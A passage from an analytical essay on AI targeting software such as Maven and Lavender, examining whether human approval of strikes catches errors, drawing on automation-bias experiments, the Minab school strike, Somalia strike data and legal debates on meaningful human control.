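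A second reply is that the final approval is only a small part of the scrutiny. In a hypothetical case from The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. An intelligence team has already spent sixteen hours studying the pattern of life around the target, meaning who comes and goes and when. Several people have usually worked on a planned target before it reaches the person who approves the strike, so even an 86-second final review could follow days of careful analysis.

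This is a good reason not to treat 20 seconds or 86 seconds as a measure of total scrutiny, but the commander's own review is still a concern. The officer in The Cove's hypothetical scenario has never met the intelligence team, can't fully audit the model, and has to improvise questions under time pressure. The article suggests requiring a second person's approval for riskier strikes, such as those likely to harm civilians. It also suggests giving the legal officer a short script whose first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

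Software is also taking over some of the checks that come before the final review. Manson told Hendrix that the people developing Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision process where a human was present. With the system's help, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The account rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, and people still made the final decision to strike. Even so, anyone who defends a very short final review by pointing to earlier human work needs to show that people still do that work, because a legal minimum time for final approval would not restore it if they don't.

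### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The reported death toll is between 150 and 180, including at least 123 children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The case tests the earlier checks because the target was a building, which planners have time to look at more than once.

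The official findings have come out slowly and mostly through leaks. In March, NPR reported that a preliminary military investigation had found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause of the Iran school strike, and that AI's role was unconfirmed, according to the transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The military opened a further investigation that month but had not released the results by July, when CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July.

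The fullest account of the findings is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in a then-unreleased internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, since AI was one cause among several. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary of the same investigation for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, identifies the AI system as Maven.

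A review of any length can fail if the data is old. If a building is now a school but the analyst's only record describes it as a military site, studying that record for an hour will not reveal the error. The analyst needs to know that the record is old and needs a recent image or a second source.

It seems that people could have known the intelligence was outdated. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), a Bosnian newspaper report, says that senior commanders knowingly bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from an Iranian state broadcaster, gives a similar account and credits CNN. If this is correct, human review failed because people overrode a warning from their own databases, which is a different problem from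 trusting a machine too much.

In Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's account, however, the military did rely on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. Both accounts could be true, because the people who prepared the target may have relied on the software before commanders dismissed the warnings.

Dnevni avaz lists haste among the causes, but nothing about a school building requires checking it quickly. The attackers may have wanted to strike many places at once before Iran could react, but they set that deadline themselves and could have taken a doubtful building off the first day's list. The public accounts do not establish how long anyone spent reviewing this target.

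They also leave open whether AI put the school on the list. Much early coverage asked whether Claude had chosen it, and Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, objects that this distracted attention from Maven, the system used for the campaign's targeting. Minab is therefore weak evidence that the volume of AI recommendations overwhelmed reviewers, but stronger evidence against assuming that a fixed target has been soundly checked before anyone approves it. It also bears on the reply that armies can simply add reviewers, because the United States had cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians, according to both Erfan and Dnevni avaz.

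## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

More time for review helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. The second premise of the on-ramp argument is that they mostly won't, because of automation bias, which takes two forms. An error of commission means acting on a system's wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a logging truck that the software has labelled a launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a clinic next to a target because the software didn't mark it on the map.

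People can also err in the opposite direction, rejecting an automated system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

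### West Point cadets and civilians

The same paper reports a survey experiment from May 2025, in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had a guide to identifying the aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

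After most answers, a "teammate" offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its opinion was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

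When the AI was wrong, the civilians switched to its answer about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives 9.0% and 3.9%, but those appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including the half when the advice was right. All these figures come from the easier rounds, where a careful person could spot the mistake by checking the guide.

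The cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors. If a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, the cadet had no answer to change, so the study did not count it as automation bias. There were probably a fair number of these shared mistakes, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. They are as dangerous to the people in a misidentified aircraft as mistakes made by deferring to the AI.

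Kahn and colleagues think military education probably made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also more likely to study science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what they would have gotten by guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores.

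The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the teammate was supposed to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. The civilians changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, but the true rate is probably much lower. The figure counts rounds in which people kept their answer after correct advice, and the number of rounds suggests that in many of them the AI only confirmed an answer that was already right. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

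Identifying aircraft from a few features resembles some work that junior military personnel do. But the cadets had no intelligence file to read, no queue of other targets and no superior waiting for an answer. The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than an army would accept. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because the cadets could correct an answer only after the teammate had spoken.

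### Advice that people can't check

People deferred to the advice far more in an experiment that gave them almost nothing to check it against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone warfare with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

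Participants were reminded at the start that mistakes could kill children. After a participant made an identification, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Accuracy in the cases where it disagreed fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

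The robot's human appearance explains little of this. Online, people still reversed their answers 65% of the time when a machine with no human features displayed its verdict in a text box. They were more likely to keep their first answer if they had been confident in it.

The reversal rates cover only cases in which the robot disagreed, so they are not directly comparable with the West Point figures. But part of the difference is probably because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second.

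Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. But the participants could check little, and the same is true of an officer in a hurried review who sees a target's label and little of the evidence behind it, like the artillery targeter Manson described.

### Earlier experiments

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but not enough to know where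 it fails.

The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. When the advice came from AI, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

Two decades earlier, the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how much a computer should help an operator choose which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering undergraduates for about an hour and a half and gave them printed mock-ups of a decision aid. One version showed the data in a table, and the other added icons that marked the computer's suggestions.

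Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the aid could produce automation bias, so they kept automation to a minimum in the retargeting decision. A computer could easily work out which missiles had enough fuel, but it might lack the information that an intelligence agency expected another target to appear soon. Retargeting missiles was closer to targeting work than identifying aircraft, but the target was already chosen, so the experiment could not show whether someone would notice if it were a school.

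Experiments like these may overstate how often professionals defer, because the evidence for automation bias is much weaker where experts do realistic tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. In all four, experts did work that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine used online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

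The survey suggests that many participants deferred because they had no incentive to check. Targeting staff know that lives depend on their decisions, which should make them more careful, but their superiors may reward them for approving targets quickly.

### What makes deference worse

Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that pressure and stress increase automation bias. Both are common in war. Amoroso and colleagues explain the effect of tight deadlines and heavy workloads using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis. Reviewers can see the software's recommendation immediately, but finding a reason to reject it may take effort. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, so even reviewers who think it over tend to reach a conclusion close to it.

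A system's good record can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 500 recommendations without finding an error will probably look less closely at the next one. Looking less closely saves time on most targets, but it leaves the officer less alert when a rare error appears.

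Fear of blame also gives reviewers a reason to approve recommendations they doubt. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides the software may be blamed personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. Suppose an officer rejects a suspected launcher and it later kills friendly soldiers. The officer is on record as having rejected it, whereas an officer who approves a strike on what turns out to be a civilian truck can point to the software's recommendation.

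Commanders can also order reviewers to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology. They suspect that Lavender's use in Gaza reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, and they doubt reports that reviewers had only seconds to check each target.

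### Somalia after Maven

Experimenters know which advice is wrong because they made it wrong. Field evidence is much cruder because outsiders seldom know which strikes in a war involved AI at all. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the civilian harm monitor Airwars, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, Maven's image recognition software arrived at an air base there.

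Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes to more than 1 in 5 could well be chance with so few strikes.

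The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived database page, puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The minimums in the before-and-after comparison total 104, more than the 91 on the Airwars page, so the comparison probably draws on weaker reports or newer records.

The bigger difficulty is that other things changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

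Maven's designers also wanted more strikes, since they meant the software to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. So the software may have added to the number of strikes even if it made none of them less accurate. Comparing this conflict with a similar one where the rules changed but Maven was not introduced might separate the effect of the software from that of the rules, though the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

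The investigation found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which counts against claims that it had already made strikes more precise. It did not measure how well people reviewed the software's output. Manson's book reports that early Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there, according to the version of Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) on Airwars' site.

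### The strike at Barisha

One strike in Syria involved an error that none of the experiments would capture. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm, and both friends died.

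The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to conclude that the people in it were a threat. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had recognised a vehicle would have missed that mistake.

The case also complicates the idea that software helps by noticing what people overlook, because the men might have got home if nobody had noticed them. More detections mean more decisions about how to interpret them, and there may be little time to make those decisions during a raid.

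### What a weak reviewer is worth

In a hypothetical example, software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, the same share as the error rate reported for Lavender. A careful reviewer catches 70 of the errors but also rejects 90 of the 900 correct recommendations, while a deferential reviewer catches only 10 errors and rejects nine correct recommendations.

| | Wrong targets attacked | Correct targets rejected | Total attacks |
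|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 30 | 90 | 840 |
| Deferential reviewer | 90 | 9 | 981 |
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

Removing the careful reviewer leads to 70 more wrongful attacks, while removing the deferential one leads to only 10 more. Automation bias therefore supports the on-ramp argument, because an army loses little protection by removing reviewers who accept nearly everything.

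But the same numbers give a stronger reason to repair the review than to abolish it. Making the deferential reviewer careful would prevent 60 wrongful attacks, while removing that reviewer would add 10. Evidence that review is weak therefore can't show by itself that an army will abolish it, because that depends on what repair costs and how much the army cares about the errors.

A careful reviewer also rejects some correct recommendations, although staff can propose a fixed target again the next day. The number of errors caught is misleading without the number of correct recommendations rejected. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, someone who rejected every tenth one without looking would catch about 10 errors but would also reject about 90 correct targets.

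Review is harder to justify when the software is more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the careful reviewer works at the same rates, the reviewer catches seven errors and rejects 99 correct targets, or about 14 mistaken rejections for each error caught, compared with 1.3 before. Review is then worth keeping only if attacking a wrong target is at least 14 times as bad as missing a correct one. Many people would say that killing a family is far more than 14 times as bad, but a commander under rocket fire may not agree. The reviewer's rates would probably change too, because accurate software makes people less watchful.

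### Ways to repair review

Training is the remedy with the most suggestive evidence. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn found the least switching among people who knew most about AI. Neither study assigned people to training at random, so the differences may come from who chose to learn about AI or join the army. Training also has limits, as *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

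Designers can make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An interface that shows a confidence score next to an "accept" button might therefore do more harm than one that opens the latest image and its date. CSET also recommends keeping the design consistent across upgrades, so that users don't carry over assumptions that no longer hold.

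Interface design choices also determine who can fairly answer for a mistake, because an officer can hardly take responsibility for weighing evidence that the screen never showed. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that interface design raises ethical issues that people do not always recognise.

Another proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's advice only when someone asks for it. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals.

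Participants in both experiments answered before they received the machine's advice. Most people in the robot study still gave way when the robot disagreed, while the cadets seldom switched to wrong advice. A first judgement probably protects people only if they have evidence to return to when the machine contradicts them. Neither study shows how much answering first helps, because neither included a group that saw the advice first.

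Independent judgement is also hard to arrange when software finds the targets, because an analyst who opens an entry already knows that the system has flagged something. A headquarters could hide the label and the score, give the analyst the images and intercepts, and mix in places the software had not flagged. But that would take more of the time the software was supposed to save.

None of this will help much if officers still suffer for cautious rejections but not for careless approvals. Commanders could reward reviewers for catching errors, but first they need to know which recommendations were wrong. In the invented example, approval logs would show that the careful reviewer rejected 160 recommendations and the deferential one 19, but not that 70 of those 160 recommendations were wrong. Unless someone plants known errors or investigates the rejected targets afterwards, a commander may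 conclude that the careful reviewer is slowing down operations.

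## If approval becomes a formality, is the engagement already autonomous?

If an officer approves every target that software recommends, the software has in effect chosen the targets. Some lawyers and campaigners conclude that a strike approved this way is already autonomous in substance. If they are right, the last step in the on-ramp argument, dropping the approval, would only formalize existing practice.

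Blanchard and Bruun come close to this view. They write that, at worst, an army uses a support system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon because the operator passively approves whatever it recommends.

A version of the claim appeared in a July 2024 draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The draft's definition also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36, an advocacy group, supported the sentence in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) as a way to close a loophole. The GGE's *Rolling text* (December 2025) no longer contains it.

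Even the 2024 wording would probably not have covered Lavender, which produced lists of names at headquarters, because the same draft excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. It could have covered a missile launcher whose operator confirms every shot by reflex.

### The case that nothing is left to remove

The law of war requires people to judge whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions are feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for UN talks, argues that people need training, information, time and suitable procedures to make these judgements. An officer who can't tell how reliable the software's output is may apply the law to the wrong facts without knowing it. The briefing therefore asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not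 "de facto automated".

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an April 2026 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, Villar focuses on what the approver knows. Anthropic had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, and Villar objects that this puts too much weight on a human's presence. For Villar, control includes being able to intervene in time, and judgement means working out whether a particular target is lawful in the circumstances, which can change quickly. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part.

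With an autonomous weapon, people make that judgement too early and too generally. Villar argues that with a support system, the software selects data as relevant and turns it into a finished target profile, so the approver never learns the context. The approval then gives the strike a false legitimacy, because the public assumes someone took proper care.

This argument is strongest against a tool that displays little more than a name and a score. Villar accepts that software that only presents information leaves room for judgement, but many tools could both recommend a target and show the evidence. With those tools, whether the approver lacks context depends on what the screen shows and how long they have to look at it.

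Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, requires that people understand and can direct a use of force, not merely be present. Amoroso and colleagues extend this standard to decision support. They argue that a person should be a fail-safe when the machine errs, someone who can answer for the result, and a moral agent in a decision about life and death. An approver without the time or freedom to fill these roles provides only a "procedural façade of control".

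Their extended standard requires decision-makers to be able to check whether the software has perceived the situation correctly, judge its recommendation carefully, estimate the effects of acting on it and filter out bad advice. They propose interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that teaches scepticism as well as how to operate the software. Training should also address the habit of accepting advice only when it confirms a stereotype.

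These writers all claim that nominal approval fails morally and legally in much the same way as no approval, though none quite says that decision support and autonomous weapons are the same. Human Rights Watch leaves autonomous weapons out of its briefing and wants a separate treaty for them. Villar concedes that support systems don't pull the trigger, and Amoroso and colleagues call them functionally different from autonomous weapons.

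### Control without approval

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control in American policy. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop describing humans as in or on the loop, because the description applies equally to an alert analyst and an inattentive one.

He also objects that Directive 3000.09 leaves out software that nominates targets. In a 2020 exercise, the Army tested a ground station called TITAN that compiled sensor data, a program called Prometheus that recognised threats and produced coordinates, and a program called FIRESTORM that matched targets with weapons. Together they carried out many of the steps that lead up to firing, yet the directive governed none of them.

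Under DiNapoli's test, a person must be able to understand and shape the system's outcomes. That person may be a designer or tester, an operator, or a supervisor, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on contributes no meaningful control, but the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, can pass the test even in fully automatic mode because engineers have worked out and tested beforehand what counts as a threat.

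The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that control during development can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects a target. The C-RAM also has an unusually easy task, because engineers can describe a mortar shell in flight far more precisely than they can describe a militant. Testing therefore offers much less assurance for a system like Lavender than for the C-RAM.

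DiNapoli's argument still exposes a weakness in the claim that nominal approval amounts to autonomy. Approving each target is different from meaningfully controlling the system. A rubber-stamped air strike may be under worse control than an automatic gun and still not be autonomous, because someone must approve it first.

### What an approver with 20 seconds still does

DiNapoli lists nine roles that a human in the loop can play, taken from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. Besides correcting errors, a person may stop the system in an emergency, slow it down or take responsibility for it. Some of these roles require very little thought, so a person might still fill them even in the 20-second reviews that one source described for Lavender.

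An officer who checks only that the target is male would stop a strike on a woman whom the software had mistaken for a male militant, but would not notice that a man had merely bought a militant's old phone. Most of the protection against error has gone, but the attack still needs the officer's approval, whereas under a veto it would go ahead unless the officer objected.

**Limiting the rate of strikes.** At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 180 targets an hour, or 2,160 in a 12-hour shift. Three people could approve the 5,000 targets a day that Manson gave as Maven's capacity. A shortage of aircraft and bombs would limit an air force's strikes long before the approvals did. But if 100 armed drones each found a target in the same minute, a single approver would need 33 minutes to approve them all. That delay would seriously hinder a flash war, unless the approver is allowed to accept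 all 100 with one click.

**Approval needs a communications link.** Even if the officer looks only briefly, the answer has to reach a weapon or its crew, so jamming can block the attack. Armies see this as a defect, and the designers in Anderson and Waxman's story removed the operator because of it. It gives civilians near the front accidental protection for as long as the weapon has to wait for an answer.

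**Halting a campaign.** Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon. A commander can order the approvers to stop, and even careless approvers can obey. No new strikes will start once they have the order, though missiles already in flight will still land. If autonomous munitions are already searching for targets, the order has to reach each of them. If one has lost its radio link and can fly for another 40 minutes, it could still attack at 12:35.

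Other safeguards can replace part of this. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, and for limits on where and how long a weapon operates and how many engagements it undertakes. These measures would limit the rate of attacks and help end them without anyone examining a target. Article 36 warns against treating deactivation mechanisms as a solution in themselves.

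**Identifying a responsible person.** A log can still show who approved the strike, but that may be the wrong person to blame. DiNapoli uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame whoever operates a machine. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or introduced it faced any known consequences. An officer with 20 seconds per target is in a similar position, since a superior probably set the pace.

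Someone can still be held responsible for a strike when there is no approver. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If the area was full of men in blue hats, the commander's instructions were at fault. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the people who designed and tested it may be responsible.

Without an approver, there is no longer a person who decides on each particular target, who could refuse approval, and who may later talk about it. The public knows about the 20-second reviews because people involved in the targeting described them to journalists. A munition that picks its own target leaves data behind, but the army that owns the munition will usually own the data too.

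### What the law asks in each case

The legal problem also changes when there is no longer a human approver. Blanchard and Bruun explain that users of an autonomous weapon make their legal assessments before they activate it. The question is whether they can reasonably foresee and control its effects, so that those assessments still hold when it attacks. With decision support, a person makes the assessment with the software's help, and the question is how far that person may rely on the machine, since the law allows such reliance only within limits.

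According to published accounts, officers using Lavender knew which house they were bombing and roughly what the bomb would do, but they had barely checked whether the man they meant to kill was a militant. Rules that focus on unpredictable weapons could therefore miss the main fault in a strike approved as a formality.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) gives another reason to keep the two problems separate. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC suggests that users of an autonomous weapon must complete this verification before launch. Sari argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, and nobody knows before launch which one that will be. The same difficulty applies to judging whether civilian harm would be disproportionate, because that judgement presupposes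 a verified target.

An approver, by contrast, acts when the target is known. Twenty seconds may be far too short to verify anything, but the army could have allowed more time. Human Rights Watch argues that the army can't excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure it created. Without an approver, a machine has to do at least part of the verification, and lawyers have to settle how much it may do.

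Nominal approval can also let a system avoid legal review. States bound by the relevant treaty must review the legality of new weapons, and this duty plainly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear that the duty covers support software, although the ICRC argues that software that influences how weapons are used should be reviewed. An army may therefore have a legal reason to keep a human approver who contributes nothing.

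### The size of the remaining step

For someone the software has wrongly identified, most of the loss comes when approval becomes a formality. Error checking, judgement about the particular target and any fair basis for blaming the approver have then largely disappeared. In the earlier invented example, removing a reviewer who caught only 10 of 100 errors led to just 10 more wrongful attacks. From that person's perspective, the on-ramp argument is right that the last step is small.

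Until someone removes the approval step, it still serves some functions, most of which concern the operation as a whole. A strike doesn't go ahead if no one responds, jamming can block it, and a commander can stop new attacks with one order to the staff. Each attack also waits for a person, unless the army allows approval in batches.

Comparing single strikes therefore understates the effect that removing approval can have. Suppose that without approval the same army could attack 3,000 targets a day instead of 1,000, and that 10% are still wrong. Wrongful attacks would rise from 90 a day under the deferential reviewer to 300. Of the 210 additional wrongful attacks, 30 would come from losing the reviewer's checks on 3,000 targets and 180 from the larger number of strikes.

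Skipping a 20-second approval makes little difference when the target is a building, but it may determine whether an attack is possible at all when drones have lost their radio link or a swarm finds a hundred targets at once. Militaries will therefore be most tempted to remove a token approver in the situations where that person's remaining functions matter most.

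## How closely are recommendation systems connected to weapons?

The third premise of the on-ramp argument is that armed forces connect recommendation software to weapons. The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case, although its parent programme's budget is classified, and Kraus notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) that journalists have for years been unable to learn about it through freedom-of-information requests.

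Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Officials said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix that targeting had been the intention. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who approved the project, described two kinds of autonomy to Manson, "autonomy on the move," meaning robots that would cross the front lines ahead of people, and "autonomy at rest," meaning software that finds targets and matches them with weapons. The Maven Smart System roughly became the second kind. People still take part at several stages, but Manson said the process could in principle become automated. So at least one of the project's founders saw targeting software and autonomous weapons as parts of the same plan.

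Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. He hoped Google would build the map, but Google let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir built it instead, and in 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting.

### A target's path to the launcher

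Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy rocket launcher parked in a field. The steps below combine accounts of several American units between 2023 and 2026, and no single unit necessarily uses them all.

A Maven tool called BAS-T automatically scans images for military equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns and radars. It marks what it finds on a map that the whole staff can see, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a Field Artillery Association article by a targeting officer in the corps.

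People then have to confirm the detection. An artillery intelligence officer and the image analysts compare it with three documents that the commander approved earlier. One lists the most valuable types of target, another sets standards for the information about a target, and the third gives guidance on how to attack each type. Analysts also accept or reject the software's detections, which helps improve the model. The three documents serve much of the same function as an autonomous weapon's target profile, since they specify in general terms what to attack, and software could probably apply large parts of them. Carefully examining the image and whatever is next to the launcher would be harder to automate.

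Once staff accept the launcher, it goes into Maven's Target Workbench, a list of targets in order of priority. Sensitive targets need further approval.

The next step is to choose a weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user compares nearby aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user then picks one and orders the strike in the same program. *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning* (Manson, 2024) reports that in February 2024 Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, expected the US military to need five years to get comfortable letting AI recommend weapons. The feature arrived within about two years, though a demonstration can't show how often officers follow its ranking.

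If the user chooses artillery, the target goes to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which has been the Army's main artillery fire-control software since 1995. AFATDS turns the target into a fire mission, the instructions that a gun or launcher needs. If the user chooses an aircraft, Maven can send the target over a military data network. In both cases, one program sends the coordinates to another.

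More people act before a weapon fires. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) lists the steps between a target and a howitzer in one Army division. A strike cell vets the target by hand. Another cell chooses the type of weapon and manages the airspace. A third group picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a fire direction cell passes the mission to the gun. In another division, Soldier Systems reports, a fire direction officer works out whether, when and how to fire. The crew loads the howitzer, and someone pulls a lanyard to fire it.

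An aircraft may need fewer steps between a recommendation and firing. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan relays a Palantir representative's example in which the company's software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

The howitzer's route has at least five groups of people on it, but they don't all check the same thing. Only those who study the images can tell a launcher from a logging truck. The gun crew may be many kilometres away and receives little more than aiming data, so it can refuse to fire or obey an order to stop, but it can't catch a wrong identification. An army could therefore automate several of the other steps and lose almost no protection against mistaken identity. But if the people who look at the images accept detections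 by reflex, the army loses most of that protection even if it keeps people at every step.

### How the connections developed

The first reported test took place in 2020. According to a Bloomberg account that OODA Loop excerpts, an AI program scanned satellite images at an Army base in North Carolina and picked out a decommissioned tank. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, an order to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank.

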